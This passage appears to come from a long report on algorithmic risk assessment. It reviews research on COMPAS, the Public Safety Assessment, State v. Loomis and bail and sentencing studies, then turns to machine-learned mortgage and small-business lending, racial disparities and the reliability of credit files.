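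Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items identify a defendant's needs, such as treatment. It suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their two-factor model on the data they had used to build it, which would exaggerate its accuracy. That is a serious problem for a model with many inputs and few cases, but a model with two inputs and thousands of cases is unlikely to learn many chance patterns. The correction about the six inputs makes it less surprising that a two-factor model matched COMPAS's accuracy, but it is not evidence that COMPAS predicts any better.

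Holsinger and colleagues made the stronger objection that the participants had advantages over judges. They saw only facts known to predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to pick them out of a thick file. They also learned after every answer whether they had been right, while judges rarely find out what happened to the people they release. Participants could also earn a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%. Even with these advantages, individual participants were slightly less accurate than COMPAS, and the difference was statistically significant.

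Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under the original conditions, people were 64% accurate and COMPAS 65%, close to the original result. The researchers then asked participants to predict which defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, as only 11% were. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants who got feedback 83%, and those who didn't only 60%, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the true rate.

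The 89% is no higher than the accuracy of predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime. A better test is how well people and software rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues ran this test with records from another risk tool, the LSI-R, in a state where 9% of people returned to prison. They gave participants fuller descriptions, including work history and drug use. The half of the group that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of the people who returned, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The half that the LSI-R rated riskiest contained 74%, and the half that a new statistical model rated riskiest contained 80%.

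These results fit the older research on experts and formulas. People can predict as well as a formula when somebody has already selected the few facts that matter and corrects their mistakes along the way, but they do worse than the formula when they have to weigh more information without that help. Neither experiment tested judges, so the size of a risk score's advantage in a real court remained uncertain.

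### A rule list short enough to memorise

The two-factor model suggested that COMPAS was more complicated than it needed to be. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had already reached a similar conclusion using a program called CORELS, which builds lists of if-then rules. It starts with a stock of simple conditions and tries them in different orders. Whenever it can prove that no way of finishing a partial list would beat the best list so far, it discards that list and all its extensions. At the end it can certify that no other list made from those conditions achieves a better balance of accuracy and brevity on the data. For Broward County, one of its lists predicts a new arrest within two years for:

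- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On cases CORELS had not used to build the rules, its lists were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

The rule list is a learned system, since a program chose its conditions and age limits from records, while COMPAS is based more on experts' theories about crime. The comparison therefore shows that a learned system can be as easy to read as hand-written rules, not that hand-written rules work better. It also suggests that the data added little beyond the exact cut-offs. Holsinger and colleagues point out that a quick internet search turns up age, sex and criminal history as leading predictors, so an informed person could probably have written a similar rule by hand that did nearly as well, though the studies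 did not test one. Learning may help more with upkeep. Wang and Han, who also found that readable models matched opaque ones, suggest that models may be more accurate if developers train them separately for each place and keep them up to date.

Making a rule readable does not make it more neutral. The list had racial gaps in its errors similar to those of COMPAS. It flags every man of 19, but a woman of 19 only if she has more than three previous offences. CORELS also treats a false alarm as being just as bad as a missed reoffender, whereas Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is 2.6 to 15 or more times as bad. Under the threshold formula for detention, a ratio of 2.6 would lower the cut-off from a 50% risk to 28%, and a ratio of 15 would lower it to about 6%, so the list would flag far more people.

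With the short list, a defendant can see all this and object to it. But when Rudin and colleagues found people in Broward County with long criminal records and low COMPAS scores, they could not tell whether the cause was a typing error, a missing record or the formula itself. A Wisconsin defendant unsuccessfully challenged the secrecy of COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

### Arrests instead of crimes

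Everyone in the dispute measured reoffending by new arrests, but many offenders are never caught. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as not reoffending had therefore probably committed new crimes without being arrested.

If the police caught offenders of every race equally often, counting arrests instead of offences would lower all the figures without favouring anybody. But suppose 400 out of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and the police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 20% and 10%. A score perfectly calibrated to those records will pass Northpointe's test, yet it will rate the first group as twice as risky although both groups reoffend at the same rate. ProPublica's measure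 would be misleading too. In the second group, 300 of the 900 people without a new arrest did reoffend, and any whom the score flagged would count as false positives.

The problem is worst for drug offences, for which Black Americans are almost four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested, according to Dressel and Farid's paper. Many researchers therefore preferred to test risk scores against arrests for violent crime, where the police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) showed that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes also varies with the offender's race, which weakened that solution. Better statistics cannot fix this, because a model has no data on crimes that are missing from the records.

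### Naming a measure

After this dispute, anyone who called a score unbiased could no longer leave the word undefined and had to say which measure they meant, for which groups and against what outcome. COMPAS passed Northpointe's test for race but would have failed the same test for sex. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate scale for women, but Broward County did not use it. Using it would have meant taking sex, a protected trait, into account, so the county could not have a score that both ignored sex and corresponded to the same reoffending rate for men and women.

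Each of the rival measures has good reasons behind it. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if the same score meant different risks in different groups, a judge would have an incentive to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's race. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, while a future victim has more reason to care about the false negative rate. Chouldechova, who still favours data-driven tools over unaided judgement, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Researchers can use Broward County's records to estimate how each measure would harm each group, but officials have to decide which of those harms is more acceptable.

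## What courts did with risk scores, 2011 to 2026

Many American courts adopted risk scores before the COMPAS dispute began, and others did so while it continued. According to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), supporters of the scores hoped that data-driven tools would standardise judges' decisions and reserve jail for the people most likely to offend. Researchers who later compared decisions made with and without the scores mostly found small or temporary changes.

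### Kentucky and the Public Safety Assessment

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. A 2011 law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider the score. It recommended release without money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but judges could decide otherwise. The legislature mainly wanted to control the cost of jails and prisons, but it also wrote the neutrality argument into the statute, which defines a pretrial risk assessment as an "objective, research-based, validated assessment tool".

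Two years later Kentucky replaced its own points scale with the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a Texas philanthropy, had paid to develop it and wanted a score that any court could use. Anne Milgram, who ran the foundation's criminal justice work, argued in a 2013 talk that judges relied on instinct, as baseball scouts once had, and needed an objective measure of risk. *Public safety assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020), a validation study funded by the foundation, describes the aim as reducing the burden on vulnerable people.

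The PSA is a learned system that a court clerk can work out by hand. Its developers fitted weights to about 750,000 past cases and expressed them as whole numbers, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). It has nine inputs, eight of them about the current charge and criminal history and one about age, and it leaves out race and sex. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. Unlike the COMPAS formula, its points are public. These are the ones for a new arrest:

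| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge already pending | 3 |
| Previous misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Previous felony conviction | 1 |
| Previous violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Previous sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

A 21-year-old with a pending charge and no convictions has five points, which converts to a score of 4. A 40-year-old who has been to prison and has a misdemeanour and a felony conviction has four points, which converts to a score of 3.

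Each place that uses the PSA adopts a separate framework that turns scores into recommendations, such as release with monthly check-ins. Local officials choose the framework's thresholds.

### The estimate from New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provided the strongest evidence that risk scores could improve on judges' decisions. Its model, trained on several hundred thousand New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, predicted who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that state law directed judges to consider.

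Comparing the model with the judges meant dealing with the same gap that Durand found in loan records, because nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court if released.

Their solution relied on some judges being more lenient than others even though the court's schedule gives them similar cases. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each handle 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 108 miss court. The model starts with the lenient judge's 900 and jails the 100 it considers riskiest. If 45 of those 100 had missed court, 90 no-shows remain among the other 800, fewer than the strict judge's 108. Both methods jail 200 people, including the 100 the lenient judge jailed, but the model's choices prevent more missed court dates. Evaluating those choices requires outcomes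 only for people the lenient judge released, and the court has those.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model did better than the stricter judges in this kind of test. They also simulated a policy in which the model ranked every defendant by risk. The policy could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. Either could be done while reducing racial disparities. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released had missed court.

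The simulation needs a stronger assumption than the comparison of judges, because it releases some people whom every judge might have jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those people's behavior from that of released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed them because of something said in court that wasn't in the data, the estimate could be too optimistic.

Judges might also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test that counts a judge's decisions as mistaken only if no consistent preferences, combined with accurate use of the available information, could explain them. Courthouse News reported that at least 20% of New York City judges failed the test, and the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied the same method to the data that Kleinberg and colleagues had used. The result supports the claim that some judges predict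 badly, but does not establish that most do.

The work also led to a new algorithm. New York's Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit that interviews defendants before bail hearings, funded its construction at the Crime Lab, according to an acknowledgement in Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021).

### *State v. Loomis*

Courts also used COMPAS at sentencing, where the secrecy of its formula raised a constitutional question. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

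Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither he nor the judge could find out how it weighted his answers. According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state replied that he had seen his scores and itemised answers and could challenge any errors. That would let him challenge a wrong answer on the questionnaire but not a wrong weight in the formula. Loomis also objected that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

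On 13 July 2016, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the participating justices of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously ruled against Loomis. They held that a judge may consider a COMPAS risk score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must have other, independent reasons for the sentence. The court also accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates and that including sex made the score more accurate. It therefore preferred a score with weights from data to one that ignored a protected trait, and the Austrian employment service later made the same choice.

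The court also ordered that any sentencing report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

1. the company treats the formula as a secret, so nobody can disclose how it weights the factors or calculates the score
2. the score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals
3. the score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
4. some studies had asked whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
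5. its makers designed it to help prison and probation staff after sentencing, not to set sentences

A judge who reads all five warnings still does not know how large any of these problems is or how much to discount a score because of them. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever the instructions said. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring, wrote that the court did not understand COMPAS well enough. The court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief that might have explained the tool.

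The company, equivant, presented the decision as an endorsement. It published *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* under a heading stating that the court "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing", though it also quoted the condition that judges use the score properly. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### What happened in Kentucky

Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, used records of more than a million Kentucky cases to study the effects of the 2011 law. In the first months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reported. Total releases rose much less, because many of these defendants would previously have paid bail and been released. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also rose slightly. By the start of 2016 more than half of the 13-point increase had disappeared, and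 Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

Courts began using the PSA during this decline. In 2014 the Arnold Foundation announced that crime by released defendants had fallen nearly 15% in the score's first six months of use, but Stevenson, using a longer record, found no lasting improvement.

According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have been 37 percentage points higher if judges had followed every recommendation. Although the same scoring method was used across the state, some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never did.

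The early increase might have come from better information or from the recommendation itself. Albright could separate the two because Kentucky calculated its score the same way before and after June 2011, and only the recommendation was new. The recommendation applied to defendants below the high-risk cut-off, so Albright compared changes in their bail with changes for defendants above it. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for the low- and moderate-risk group. Some of this rise could have come from judges who hadn't looked at the score until the law required it, but Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30 to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

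Judges could already see that defendants accused of a misdemeanour were low-risk if they had no previous convictions, missed court dates or pending charges, so a score added nothing. The share of these defendants given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the state advised release. The Illinois parole board had wanted Burgess's table for a similar reason in the 1930s.

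Judges did not extend this leniency equally. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive it, although the recommendation was the same. In a 2023 draft of the study, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants' higher average scores would have produced an overall gap of 3.3 points, but the actual gap was 9.3.

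In her first paper on the law, in 2019, Albright attributed part of this to geography, since judges in whiter counties changed their habits more. But individual judges also overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Stevenson, who studied detention instead of the initial bail decision, found no effect on racial disparities once she accounted for regional trends. The two results are compatible, because a defendant who receives money bail may still pay it and go home.

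### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For non-violent offenders, a score below a cut-off led to a recommendation against jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score allowed a longer sentence than the guidelines otherwise recommended. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below each cut-off with people just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation.

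The scores influenced judges. Non-violent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their own cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were 34% longer. Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion on the basis of their scores received it.

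Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders eligible for scoring with ineligible offenders, before and after the change, to measure its overall effect. For non-violent offenders, total incarceration stayed the same because lighter sentences for people with low scores offset heavier ones for people with high scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify riskier people. Judges also used the scores less over time.

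Age was much of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they received higher risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, and young people's sentences would have become 53% longer relative to everyone else's.

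This result also affects how to read the New York estimate. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have predicted the danger correctly but decided that a teenager should not be in jail. The release looks like a mistake in a simulation that counts only missed court dates or new arrests. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier research overestimated how badly judges predict. New York's judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight, so they had less legal basis for mercy, but Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to hesitate over jailing young people in bail cases too.

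A study of Virginia courts found no evidence that risk scores changed racial disparities in sentencing statewide, though its estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were more forgiving of high scores when the defendant was white.

Scores for sex offenders could be used only to authorise longer sentences, but they had the unintended effect of shortening the average sentence, because judges became more lenient towards people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political blame for leniency. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on leave featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

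In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants. A legislature could reasonably accept or reject that tradeoff. *Judging Risk*, which combines Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that judges were divided about risk scores and varied widely in how they used them.

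### The trial in Dane County

The studies of Kentucky and Virginia had to separate the effect of scores from everything else that changed at the same time. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem. Over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the judge received a PSA report at the first hearing. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this assignment as essentially random. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave on a promise to return.

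The main analysis covered 1,891 cases. According to the summary in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), providing the score had a negligible effect on judges' decisions overall and on defendants' later behaviour. Judges who saw the score were more lenient towards women, while decisions about men hardly changed. The PSA does not use sex as an input, so this difference came from how judges responded to the score.

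*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the same trial and found that the recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate, meaning that judges imposed cash bail on people who would otherwise misbehave and not on others. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because they called for cash bail too often, especially for non-white defendants. The recommendations came from the county's framework as well as from the PSA, so a more lenient framework could have used the same scores to recommend cash bail less often.

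The trial took place in one county and was too small to rule out small effects. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the trial's records to simulate several judges with different habits, and the measured effect of the score changed with their behaviour. The same score might therefore have a different effect in a court whose judges have other habits.

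### When judges overrule a score

Hoffman and colleagues had found that managers who often overruled a hiring test chose workers who left sooner. In 2023, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied overrides in bail decisions. When judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events.

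This is the best evidence that courts lose accuracy by letting judges disagree with a score. The Dane County result is evidence against that, but it concerns a different score and a different local policy. To gain the accuracy, a court would have to restrict most judges while leaving the best ones free, and it could not identify the best ones without years of records. It would also have to decide whether leniency towards young people counts as an error.

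### New Jersey, California and a change of mind

New Jersey adopted the PSA as part of a larger reform. Its law, which took effect in January 2017, requires a risk instrument that is "objective, standardized, and developed based on analysis of empirical data". The law also nearly abolished money bail, allowed prosecutors to request detention at a hearing with a defence lawyer present, and set deadlines for trials. The state judiciary reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 43.9% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. The share of released defendants who came to court fell from 92.7% to 89.4%. Black people made up 54% of the jail population in both 2012 and 2018.

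The jail population had begun to fall before the law took effect, as police and courts prepared for it, so the score cannot explain all of the decline. Lucas County, Ohio, also adopted the PSA, and its pretrial detention rate went up, according to an opinion article in The Hill. Both places used the same score, so its accuracy can't easily explain the difference, though this is not a controlled comparison.

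By 2020, some of the reformers who had promoted risk scores were turning against them. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American non-profit organisation, had recommended them for years as a fairer alternative to money bail. In February 2020 it announced that they could no longer be part of its solution. It said that the tools used data reflecting structural racism, however good the science behind them. The institute thereby directly rejected the claim that recorded outcomes make a score objective. Its objection does not settle whether judges are fairer without scores, since they see the same criminal records.

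In 2018 California passed a law to replace money bail with risk assessments. The bail industry, which would have lost its business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25. Some civil rights groups also opposed the law because they expected the scores to discriminate and thought it gave judges too much power to detain people. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law. Doubts that the scores were neutral had helped to defeat it, but its defeat left California with money bail, under which release depends on what a defendant can pay.

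### Courts in 2025 and 2026

Risk scores remained in use after these defeats. Albright's 2025 paper cites a survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which found that every state used one somewhere in its criminal justice system. New Jersey kept the PSA. Illinois, which abolished money bail in September 2023, lets judges consult a risk score but does not allow them to deny release on that basis alone.

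The political argument had meanwhile moved from risk scores to cash bail. In August 2025, President Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal money from places that had largely ended cash bail, whether or not they used risk scores.

Researchers have also begun to change what they want a score to predict. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges make the first release decision from written files, without a hearing. Only some received the PSA with the police statement and the charges. The paper proposes a counterfactual score, which predicts how a defendant would behave under different decisions by the judge. The PSA estimates only how risky someone is, and cash bail or monitoring may not change what a risky person does.

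## Machine-learned lending compared with loan officers, 2015 to 2026

Mortgages allow a more direct test of the neutrality argument than bail or sentencing. American mortgage lenders record applicants' race, credit files show who later fell behind on their debts, and a statistical program and a person both assess most applications. Newer studies can compare how software and people judge the same applicants, whereas the Federal Reserve's 2007 report could not compare credit scores with the loan officers they had replaced.

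### Who causes the gap in refusals

Nearly 90% of typical mortgage applications go through one of three automated underwriting systems. They belong to Freddie Mac, its sister company Fannie Mae, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures loans to people with small down payments. The systems use statistical models to score applications for risk of default, and are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. They only make recommendations, and the lender's own underwriter makes the decision.

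*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used this arrangement to estimate how much of the racial gap in refusals comes from lenders treating similar applicants differently. The data, described in their 2024 draft, cover nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants.

| Comparison | Black–white gap in refusals, in percentage points |
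|---|---|
| All applicants, lenders' decisions | 9 |
| All applicants, if the software's recommendations had been final | about 9 |
| Applicants with the same recommendation, lenders' decisions | 4.3 |
| The same, also adjusted for credit score, debts, income, lender and other factors | 2 |

Lenders refused more applicants of every race than the software would have, so making its recommendations final would have let more people borrow. But the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants would have stayed about the same, mainly because Black applicants' credit scores were 40 points lower on average and their debts were larger relative to their incomes.

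This study could attribute at most the 2 points in the last row to underwriters treating similar applicants differently. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s, which also had detailed financial records, put the figure at about 8 points. Bhutta and colleagues suspect that even 2 is too high. Among the 100 largest lenders, those that were strictest with white applicants also had the largest unexplained gaps, and the least strict had almost none. Strict lenders may require things that the data do not record, such as cash savings, which Black applicants may have less often. The software's recommendations fit this explanation. The software had no information on race, yet Black applicants were 1.5 points less likely to get a favourable recommendation than white applicants with the same recorded finances.

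The explanation is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants. They had unexplained gaps of 1 and 1.4 points in lenders' decisions but almost none in the software's recommendations. Lenders often attributed these refusals to incomplete or unverified paperwork. A borrower survey suggested that minority customers received worse service, so some may have had less help with their forms.

Bhutta and colleagues found that the remaining gap was, if anything, larger at fintech lenders, which take applications online and automate more of the process. If prejudiced underwriters caused the gap, it should be smaller at these lenders.

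### What borrowers pay

An earlier study was more favourable to online lenders. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in a draft of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, estimated that discrimination had led lenders to reject between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, lenders who met applicants in person rejected minorities about 6% more often, while algorithmic lenders rejected them no more often than anyone else. However, Bhutta and colleagues point out that these estimates did not account for applicants' credit scores. Without the scores, a difference in credit records could be mistaken for discrimination.

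Bartlett and colleagues (2022) had stronger evidence on prices. When a government-backed body guarantees a loan, the lender has little reason to charge one borrower more than another for the risk of default. In the published version, they found that Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher interest rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. The gap at fintech lenders was about the same as elsewhere on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on some FHA loans.

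Borrowers can pay "discount points" upfront to lower their interest rate, so the rate is only part of the price. On a $200,000 loan, one borrower might pay $2,000 upfront and 4.75% a year, while another pays nothing upfront and 5%. Comparing only the rates would suggest that the lender had overcharged the second borrower, even if both had chosen from the same price list. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found that minority and white borrowers faced the same list, and that differences in points offset the gaps in rates. In the 2018 and 2019 data, the unexplained gap in rates was only one or two hundredths of a percentage point, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan.

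The studies disagree about how large the price gap is, but neither side's evidence shows that algorithmic lending reliably removes it.

### Pandemic loans

Automation made a much larger difference in the Paycheck Protection Program, which Congress created in March 2020 to help small firms through the pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and set their size as a fixed share of payroll, so lenders did not need to predict who would repay. Some lenders received hundreds of times their usual number of applications and had to decide whom to serve first.

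*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) estimated owners' race from their names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintech lenders' loans but only 3.3% of small banks' loans. The difference arose partly because fintech lenders made smaller loans and reached places with few bank branches.

A comparison between small banks comes closer to isolating the effect of automation. Some of these banks handed their loan processing to a software company partway through the program. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms, initially 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not make the change. The rise was still 4.3 points after Howell and colleagues accounted for the firms' size, location and industry.

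The other comparison used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace, Lendio, had sent to different lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than others to get a loan at conventional lenders, but there was no difference at fintech lenders. Automating a bank also helped more in areas with more racial hostility, as measured by Google searches and tests of bias, which suggests that some bank staff had been discriminating.

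This is strong evidence for replacing discretion with a fixed procedure. But the software took in applications and checked payrolls, and did not need to learn from past loans who would default. A hand-written rule could have brought the same benefit, so the result supports using automation instead of loan officers but doesn't show that learned systems are better than simpler ones.

It is also compatible with the small effect of discretion in mortgage lending. Mortgage underwriters already had software recommendations and close supervision, while the banks making pandemic loans had no specific guidance on whom to serve first.

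### Replacing a simple model with a flexible one

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2023) studied a change from one learned system to another. They used administrative data on US mortgages to compare logistic regression, the traditional method of predicting default, with a more flexible machine-learning model.

An invented example based on their reasoning shows how such a change can hurt one group even if neither model uses race. Suppose borrowers are split equally among five levels of debt, and the risk of default rises with debt, slowly at first and then steeply. A simple model fits a straight line to these risks, while a flexible one follows the curve.

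| Debt level | Straight-line estimate of default | Flexible estimate, equal to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 4% |
| 4 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 9% | 10% |

Now suppose that everyone at levels 1 and 5 belongs to one group, and everyone at levels 2, 3 and 4 to another. Both groups have an average debt level of 3, and the straight line gives both an average risk of 5%. The flexible model raises the first group's average to 6% and lowers the second group's to 4.3%. It is more accurate for everyone, but the first group, whose finances vary more, now looks riskier and will pay more.

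A flexible model could also widen gaps by combining permitted inputs into an estimate of race. Whatever the causes, Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the new model. In their simulated market, it increased differences in interest rates between and within racial groups. However, they reported in a VoxEU column that it also helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. Borrowers who would otherwise have no loan may welcome an expensive one, but a higher rate hurts those who already qualified. The model's greater accuracy does not determine which effect should count for more.

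### Thin credit files

A more sophisticated model cannot supply information that is missing from a person's record. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem using the credit files of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked mortgage applicants by risk. For applicants without a mortgage, they checked for missed payments on credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans, so that they did not have to rely only on people whom lenders had approved.

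The score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. This was partly because their files were often "thin", covering few loans or few years. Accuracy was measured as the chance that the score ranks a random person who will repay above a random person who will default, so a coin toss would get 0.5. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

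A thin file can harm a good borrower even if the lender knows how unreliable it is. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender's estimate is a compromise between the applicant's record and the average applicant:

estimate = w × record + (1 − w) × average

w = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

The spread is how much applicants' true creditworthiness varies, and the noise is how far a record typically is from an applicant's true value. Suppose applicants average 600 on some scale, with a spread of 50, and a lender approves anyone it estimates at 660 or more. Two applicants have a true value of 700, and both their records happen to show exactly 700.

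- The applicant with a long record has noise of 25, so w is 2,500/3,125, or 0.80. The lender's estimate is 0.80 × 700 + 0.20 × 600 = 680, and it approves the loan.
- The applicant with a thin file has noise of 55, so w is 2,500/5,525, or 0.45. The estimate is 0.45 × 700 + 0.55 × 600 = 645, and the lender refuses.

The numbers are invented, except that the second applicant's noise is 2.2 times the first's, which is Blattner and Nelson's estimate of the difference between minority and other applicants. The lender uses the same average and threshold for both people and does not wish to favour either. The same arithmetic helps weak applicants, because a thin file moves the lender's estimate of them up towards the average. It therefore disadvantages reliable borrowers who have had little chance to show that they are reliable.

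Blattner and Nelson found that building separate models for minority and other applicants did little to narrow the gap in accuracy, as did giving both groups equal weight in a single model. This counts against the explanation, which some people give, that the gap exists because the law prevents developers from fitting a model to each racial group. About half of the gap came from files with short histories, past defaults and few types of loan. Adding data on payday loans did not help either.

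Noise could also explain the Federal Reserve's 2007 finding that the same score meant different risks for different racial groups. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, noise produced a similar pattern without any systematic error in the scores, provided that the groups' underlying risks differed.

They estimated that making scores as precise for minority applicants as for others would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points and close about half of the approval gap. A lender that used only the score, ignoring income, home equity and anything its staff had learned, would widen the gap in how often it refused creditworthy applicants. The extra information protects some minority borrowers, though the estimate does not separate the loan officer's contribution from the rest.

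### Apple Card and Earnest

In August 2019 Apple launched a credit card for which Goldman Sachs made the lending decisions. That November a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs said it did not know applicants' sex when it made its decisions.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found neither intentional discrimination nor unlawful disparate impact in the bank's lending. The regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Among couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores, and sometimes only one was named on the mortgage or had several credit cards.

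Because the bank did not consider applicants' sex, it did not apply a different standard to women, but it also judged a couple's shared finances by whose name was on the debt. A wife who had helped to pay her husband's mortgage for years could still have little credit history on file. Comparing men and women with equivalent credit files cannot show whether those files describe them equally well. The regulator warned that lawful inputs can reflect earlier discrimination.

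Goldman Sachs also tried to help applicants with little or no credit history by considering their past purchases of Apple devices. It stopped because the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

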